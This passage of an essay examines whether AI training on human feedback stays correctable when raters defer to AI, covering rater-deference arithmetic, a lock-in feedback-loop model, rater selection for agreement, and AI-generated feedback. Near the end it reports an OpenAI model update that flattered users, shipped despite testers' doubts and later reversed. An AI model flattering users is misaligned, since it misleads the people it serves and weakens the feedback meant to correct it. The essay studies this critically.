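A developer could answer that one group's silence need not matter much if others still object, because no single office decides what an AI learns. Training draws on many raters, and Sharma and colleagues note that it now often includes material generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

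A simple example supports this reply up to a point. Suppose 100 raters compare a fair draft with an unfair one that the AI recommends, and 90 percent of those who judge for themselves choose the fair one. If 20 raters defer to the AI, 72 of the 100 still choose the fair draft. If 45 defer, about half do, and any further deference would teach the preference model to favour the unfair draft.

Lost competence does less damage here if it only makes people guess. If the 45 raters who defer to the AI guessed instead, half of their guesses would be right, and 72 raters would still choose the fair draft. A rater whose ability has faded may therefore harm the training data more if she stops guessing and sensibly defers to the AI.

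Inconsistent answers from real raters may not fully cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) found that such answers leaned in particular directions in two sets of feedback data. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The reply from many raters fails if the same AI has influenced most of them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how this could happen over repeated rounds of training. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown value. In each round, the AI adds every person's belief to its own with weight w₁, and every person adds the AI's belief to hers with weight w₂. People don't subtract the part of the AI's belief that came from them, so they count their own earlier opinions again as new evidence. The group becomes confident of a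 false value if

(N − 1)w₁w₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.1, so each person takes on a tenth of the AI's confidence and the AI takes back a tenth of that. Each person returns a hundredth of the AI's original confidence, so together they return all of it. With slightly larger weights, old confidence grows every round until new evidence can no longer correct it. If the weights stay the same, adding more people who trust the AI makes this outcome more likely.

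That last result depends on the AI's total trust in people increasing as the number of people grows. If a developer averaged the raters instead, w₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to w₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. People in their model also never talk to one another, although in practice a colleague's objection might break the loop.

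Their real-world evidence is early and mixed. They analysed concepts related to morality, politics and religion in conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT. The variety of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. But the variety of topics people raise with a chatbot is only an indirect sign of what they believe.

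Recruiting more raters also helps less if developers select raters who agree with each other. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI chose raters for GPT-3 who often agreed with each other (76 percent of the time). In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five workers endorsed 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38 percent when the screen had already highlighted those labels. Choosing raters for high agreement could therefore favour people who follow the same AI.

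Written principles don't depend on raters' current opinions, but a developer can give those principles too little weight. OpenAI already had the Model Spec when it released the flattering update, and some testers had said the model seemed slightly "off". The company went ahead because user ratings were favourable. In Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explains that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company reversed its decision after users complained, so the correction came from people who could still see the fault and were willing to report it.

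Someone also has to recognise when a principle applies. A rule that nobody should lose support over something they could not help would remain in the document even if every caseworker stopped believing it. To apply it to the man in hospital, a person or an AI still has to notice the date on his letter. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of from people. If those models miss the date too, drafts that break the rule will keep getting good ratings.
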